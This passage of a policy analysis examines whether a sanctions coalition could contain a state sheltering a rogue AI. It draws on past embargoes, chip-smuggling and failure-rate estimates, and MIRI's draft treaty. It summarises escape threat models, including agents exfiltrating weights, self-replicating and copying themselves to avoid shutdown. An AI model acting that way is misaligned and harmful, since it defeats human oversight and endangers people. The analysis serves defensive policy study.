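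**A credible path to relief** addresses the complaint that sanctions will never end, which money cannot do. Attia and Grauvogel point out in *Easier In Than Out* that expiry dates, reviews and precise conditions for ending sanctions force senders to reconsider regularly whether the sanctions are still useful. Sabatini and Isard likewise recommend setting a clear, limited goal and planning the steps for easing sanctions from the start. Reviews alone are not enough, as the sanctions on Libya showed until August 1998, when the Council agreed to suspend them automatically once Libya met set conditions.

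The evidence for this remedy comes mostly from that one case, where the place of the trial changed at the same time. A single veto can block the renewal of UN sanctions that have an expiry date, or the lifting of those that have none. Suspending sanctions automatically once the target meets stated conditions avoids both problems, provided someone both sides trust decides whether it has met them. The senders also need a way to restore the sanctions if the target later breaks its promises. The Iran deal gave them one that no veto could block, but Russia and China refused to accept the sanctions it restored.

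## What erosion would mean for containing an AI haven

No state is publicly known to have sheltered a rogue AI system, so nobody knows whether compensation, monitoring or exemptions would hold together a coalition against an AI haven. Researchers have studied how a rogue system might spread and how governments might respond, but have paid little attention to how such a coalition would erode. Any lessons from the sanctions on Libya, the Taliban, Iraq or North Korea are uncertain inferences, because none of those governments was sheltering software.

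### A rogue AI may not need a host

Published scenarios tend not to include a haven. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND, an American research organisation, began in spring 2025. Current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's security advisers. They first faced a cyberattack by an unknown attacker that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, had spread through computer systems around the world and were taking over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

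RepliBench, a set of tests built by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the abilities a system would need to spread like this. These include obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing itself on other machines, and getting money or computing power. A friendly government could make each step easier, but none requires a government's consent.

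Palisade, an AI safety research group, has tested whether AI agents can copy themselves onto other computers. According to Live in the Future, a website that reviewed the test, Palisade told the agents to replicate and gave them targets with a security hole that a competent administrator would have patched. Palisade extrapolated from the results that one model could, in theory, make 13,000 copies in twelve hours. It calls this an upper bound, since an agent on a real network would have to find weak machines by itself and avoid detection.

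Vox argues that a rogue system trying to avoid being shut down would quickly copy itself to every server it could reach, and that stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three drastic responses: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse to disable electronics, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to fight the rogue system. In principle, one government could take these measures alone and quickly. An embargo is slow and needs many governments, so it would be of little use against a system that had already spread worldwide.

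A haven could still help a rogue system grow. A system running on hijacked machines could lose computing power whenever an owner noticed it, and it would struggle to connect thousands of chips closely enough to train a better version of itself. A government could provide guarded buildings, steady electricity, technicians and customs officers who don't question shipments. An embargo on a haven therefore makes most sense as a way to limit the system's growth, even if it cannot eliminate every copy.

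The coalition would also have to find out whether a government was sheltering the system or was unable to remove it. Many countries might have infected servers. Sierra Leone's failure to apply a travel ban suggests that countries without the skills to clean their servers would need help more than sanctions.

### What an embargo would have to cut

A haven would need at least four things from abroad. The comparisons in the table are inferences.

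| Supply | Closest precedent | Would a small leak matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and spare parts | Iraq's missile parts, Libya's aircraft parts | Yes, because chips last for years and accumulate |
| Money | North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency | Yes, because a small chip supply is cheap for a state |
| Network access | Flights to Libya | Yes, because one connection could carry the whole system abroad |
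| Trade in the system's services | Iraq's discounted oil, North Korea's IT workers | Less for the revenue than for the buyers' loyalty |

Seizing one shipment of chips would hurt a haven less than seizing gyroscopes hurt Iraq, because the next shipment would be just as useful. A haven could also run short of spare parts, as Libya's airline did, but its technicians could strip broken servers to repair others.

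Cutting off money would probably do little to keep a haven from getting a small supply of chips. Sixteen Nvidia H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. At that price, 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million, or up to about $62 million at the markups on China's black market. The higher figure is about 3 percent of what North Korea stole in cryptocurrency in 2025. A capable rogue system might also steal or earn money itself.

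A single neighbour could restore the haven's network access, just as one could restore flights to Libya. But restored network access would be far more serious. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second could send that abroad in about 22 hours. The haven could also use the connection to rent chips in another country, as Chinese companies have done in Malaysia, unless the embargo covered rentals as well as shipments.

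A haven could sell its AI system's services, such as software, engineering designs or scientific research. Syria bought discounted oil from Iraq and also let military goods pass through to Iraq. This suggests that even one government that came to depend on a haven's services could become its lifeline state. Customs officers would not see these services cross the border, just as they do not see the work a North Korean programmer does for a foreign employer under a false name.

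### How many chips a leaking embargo would let through

Suppose that a haven wants 20,000 H100s a year and the embargo stops 95 percent of them. One shipment of 1,000 chips then arrives each year. Suppose also that a fixed share $f$ of the working chips fails every year and that nobody repairs them. The number of smuggled chips working when the fifth shipment arrives is

$$N = 1{,}000 \times \frac{1-(1-f)^5}{f}$$

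If 9 percent fail each year, about 4,200 of the 5,000 are still working. The amounts sought and stopped are invented, but there is some evidence on failure rates.

| Chips failing each year | Basis for the rate | Working at the fifth shipment | Most the leak could ever sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent | One academic cluster | 4,600 | 27,400 |
| 9 percent | A Meta training run | 4,200 | 11,100 |
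| 30 percent | The Titan supercomputer | 2,800 | 3,300 |

The last column shows the point at which each year's failures equal the 1,000 new arrivals.

SpaceDaily reports the 9 percent rate, which comes from Meta's training of its Llama model. Compute Law Blog gives the underlying counts of 148 chip failures and 72 memory failures among 16,384 H100s in 54 days. These faults interrupted training, but some of the chips may have worked again afterwards, so 9 percent may overstate permanent losses.

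The highest failure rate comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. It cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics chips failed after about 2.8 years on average. If a chip is equally likely to fail at any age, about 30 percent fail each year. But Titan began operating in 2012, and replacement chips installed in 2017 lasted longer.

The lowest rate comes from the weakest source, an online comment mentioned by Goedecke, a technology blogger. The commenter said their academic cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years, or at most 3.7 percent a year. Goedecke also reports a February 2026 claim by the head of Amazon's cloud business that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia made from 2020 to 2024. This suggests that Titan's rate is too high for modern chips, but it does not show how many individual chips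 Amazon had replaced.

Investors often give AI chips a life of about three years, meaning the time they stay profitable. Fortune (2026) cites figures showing that an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. A haven that could not buy newer chips would have good reason to keep running old ones at a loss.

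The chips' memory gives a rough estimate of how many copies they could run. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. That is enough to hold the trillion-weight model described earlier, with 280 gigabytes left for its work. At 16 chips per copy, 4,200 chips could run about 260 copies, or about 170 at Titan's failure rate, and each copy could handle many tasks at once. Smaller models would need fewer chips. Palisade's theoretical 13,000 copies would need 208,000 chips if each copy were this large.

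The smuggled chips could also train new models. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to perform $10^{24}$ calculations, the limit above which their treaty would ban training. At the same efficiency, 4,200 would need under three days, and about 11 days to match the roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. *GATE* assumes that the largest training run by the start of 2025 took $5 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, which would take the haven's chips about 140 days.

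Large groups of chips rarely work that smoothly. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) uses two and a half years of error records from the supercomputer Delta to project that large systems need 5 to 20 percent extra capacity to cope with failures. With 4,200 chips, that would leave about 3,500 to 4,000 for training, and the longest run would take up to about 170 days.

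An embargo that stops 95 percent of chips would therefore still let a haven run a capable system and train another, but it would keep the haven far behind countries that can buy chips freely. The haven's original stock might matter more than the chips that get through. If it had 10,000 chips when the first shipment arrived, about 6,900 would still work four years later at the 9 percent failure rate, or 2,400 at Titan's rate.

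Erosion changes these numbers quickly. Suppose the share of chips the coalition stops falls from 95 percent in the first year to 90, 80, 60 and then 40 percent. At the 9 percent failure rate, the haven would have about 24,800 working smuggled chips when the fifth shipment arrived, nearly six times as many as if the embargo had held at 95 percent. Even the first slip, from 95 to 90 percent, doubles the number of chips that get through, though it may look minor to the coalition.

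### How software differs from a sheltered suspect

When Libya handed over its two suspects, everyone could see that they had arrived in the Netherlands. But a haven could hand over one copy of a rogue system and keep another. Even if it deleted every copy it knew of, it might be unable to prove that none remained. The coalition would then have little reason to promise relief, and the haven would have little reason to comply. Judging by the Libyan settlement, the coalition should ask for something it can check, such as the surrender or destruction of the haven's chips.

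A copy of a rogue system could also leave the haven. The coalition can shift its pressure when a fugitive moves to another country, but a system that reaches a second country can also stay in the first. Syria had to keep taking Iraqi oil to keep benefiting from the trade, which gave the senders repeated chances to interrupt it. A government that received a copy of the system could run it without any further trade with the haven, and restoring the embargo would not remove the copy.

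Bin Laden was thought to pay the Taliban for protection, but his fortune was limited. An AI system that could do valuable work might pay its hosts far more and have enough left to give other governments a reason to defect. A haven could win over one government with cheap research or software, much as the Soviet Union won over Argentina during the grain embargo. This inference assumes that buyers would trust work from a system that had already escaped human control.

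The system might also become more capable while the coalition weakened. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year as researchers find better methods. If the haven could use those methods, its 4,200 chips at the fifth shipment could do what would have taken about 340,000 chips four years earlier. Progress may not continue at that rate, and a haven cut off from foreign researchers might fall behind. But scientists elsewhere would presumably keep publishing, and the rogue system might do its own research.

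These changes would all make it easier for a haven to meet the earlier condition for holding out, $V > kT$. A more capable system raises $V$, the value of sheltering it. Selling the system's services lowers $k$, the monthly cost of the sanctions, and each defection lowers $T$, the number of months the haven expects them to last. Waiting usually helped earlier targets only by lowering $T$, as with Libya, whose two suspects did not become more valuable to shelter over time.

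The condition also assumes that the government is still in control. A rogue system might gain enough control over a haven's computers, finances or officials that the government could not shut it down even if it wanted to. Sanctions could still limit the supply of chips, but pressuring the government to comply would no longer work.

### Why containment might work better than the record suggests

Fear could hold together a coalition against an AI haven. Players in the RAND exercises who blamed a rogue AI for the attack wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. Namibia lost little when Libya escaped isolation, but every government would have reason to fear a rogue AI with a secure base. The textbook reward for leaving a coalition would also be smaller if leaving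 endangered the defector.

The record gives this argument only partial support. Russia voted for every set of UN sanctions on North Korea but later bought shells from it for the war in Ukraine. This suggests that a shared danger may be enough to form a coalition but not to keep a member whose priorities change. Governments would also have to agree on the danger. The RAND players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A haven could also insist that it had its system under control.

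Hardware is a stronger reason for optimism. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them, according to Scher and colleagues. A coalition that kept the cooperation of a few companies and their governments could therefore limit new supplies even if many distant members left. Iraq, by contrast, could get military goods from many foreign suppliers. China's growing chip industry and the existing smuggling trade make this advantage less secure.

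Large data centres are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000 H100-equivalents but are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The haven's 4,200 smuggled chips would fall between the first two sizes and would alone draw about 3 megawatts. A haven could divide the chips among several buildings, but the distance between them would slow their work. Fortune (2025) describes a similar trade-off for AI spread across unused chips in homes, offices and universities. Such a network can be slower than a single cluster but can better survive the loss of some machines.

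An embargo that eventually fails could still delay a haven's progress. At the 9 percent failure rate for chips, a haven limited to 1,000 new chips a year would never have more than about 11,100 smuggled chips working, little more than half of what it wanted to buy in the first year. Cutting its supply by 95 percent leaves it with one-twentieth of the chips. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed for a given model to a third each year, the haven would take about 2.7 years to make up that difference. Other countries could use those years to protect power and water systems, remove copies of the rogue system from their own networks and build tools to counter it. The delay would help them much less if they waited for the embargo to solve the problem.

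### What MIRI's draft treaty says about states that do not join

MIRI's draft agreement, published in November 2025, is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It would ban very large training runs and put most AI chips under inspection. An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would govern the agreement.

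Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out, and exports of other advanced chips would need approval and tracking. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips inside member countries, though Scher and colleagues suggest that the coalition could ban this too. Members could spy on suspected projects abroad and would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers. The draft also rewards membership by allowing only members to run large groups of AI chips, under inspection. The UN Charter offers no comparable reward to states that apply sanctions.

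If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. They could then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft calls these "Protective Actions" and allows them only as a last resort, when they are necessary and proportionate. A government taking such an action would have to publish the action's purpose and the conditions for ending it. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

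A member could take a Protective Action without a prior vote, and the Executive Council would review it afterwards. This would avoid the deadlock of the UN committees on North Korea and Iran, because no rival could veto the action in advance. But inspections would need the consent of every Executive Council member, so either the United States or China could block one. Judging by Russia's protection of North Korea, the system would be weakest if either country decided that a haven was useful.

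The draft's penalties for its own members are stronger than those in most UN sanctions. The Executive Council could require a member that broke the rules, such as by selling chips to a haven, to accept more monitoring or give up hardware, and could call for sanctions on it. A state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving and let the coalition remove or disable its large groups of chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty before its nuclear tests, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop it. They suggest alternatives such as kill switches or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. These could shrink a haven's original stock as well as its smuggled supply. But secure versions might take two to five years to develop, and would not help much with older chips that lack them.

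The legal case for force against outsiders is weak. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so members' promise not to treat a strike as aggression would not bind the country they bombed. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argues that the speed of the threat may justify acting first. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in the ordinary sense. A strike could also start a war with a haven that had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally.

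Scher and colleagues also respond to critics who fear that inspections and tracking would help authoritarian governments. They argue that a race to superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of a few people. Other critics worry that a state could quickly start a forbidden project if existing chips were left intact. Scher and colleagues accept that destroying the chips would give everyone more warning, but they think inspections can work and want to preserve the benefits of current AI. They also acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

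The draft only partly fits an AI haven because it concentrates on preventing new training, and a rogue system that already existed would only need to run. Scher and colleagues say that if a dangerous model had already been trained, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive inspections. Groups of up to 16 H100s would also stay outside routine monitoring, and by the memory estimate above, 16 is enough to run one copy of a trillion-weight model. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to be lowered to eight. That would make running such a model undetected harder, but inspectors would have many more small sites to find.
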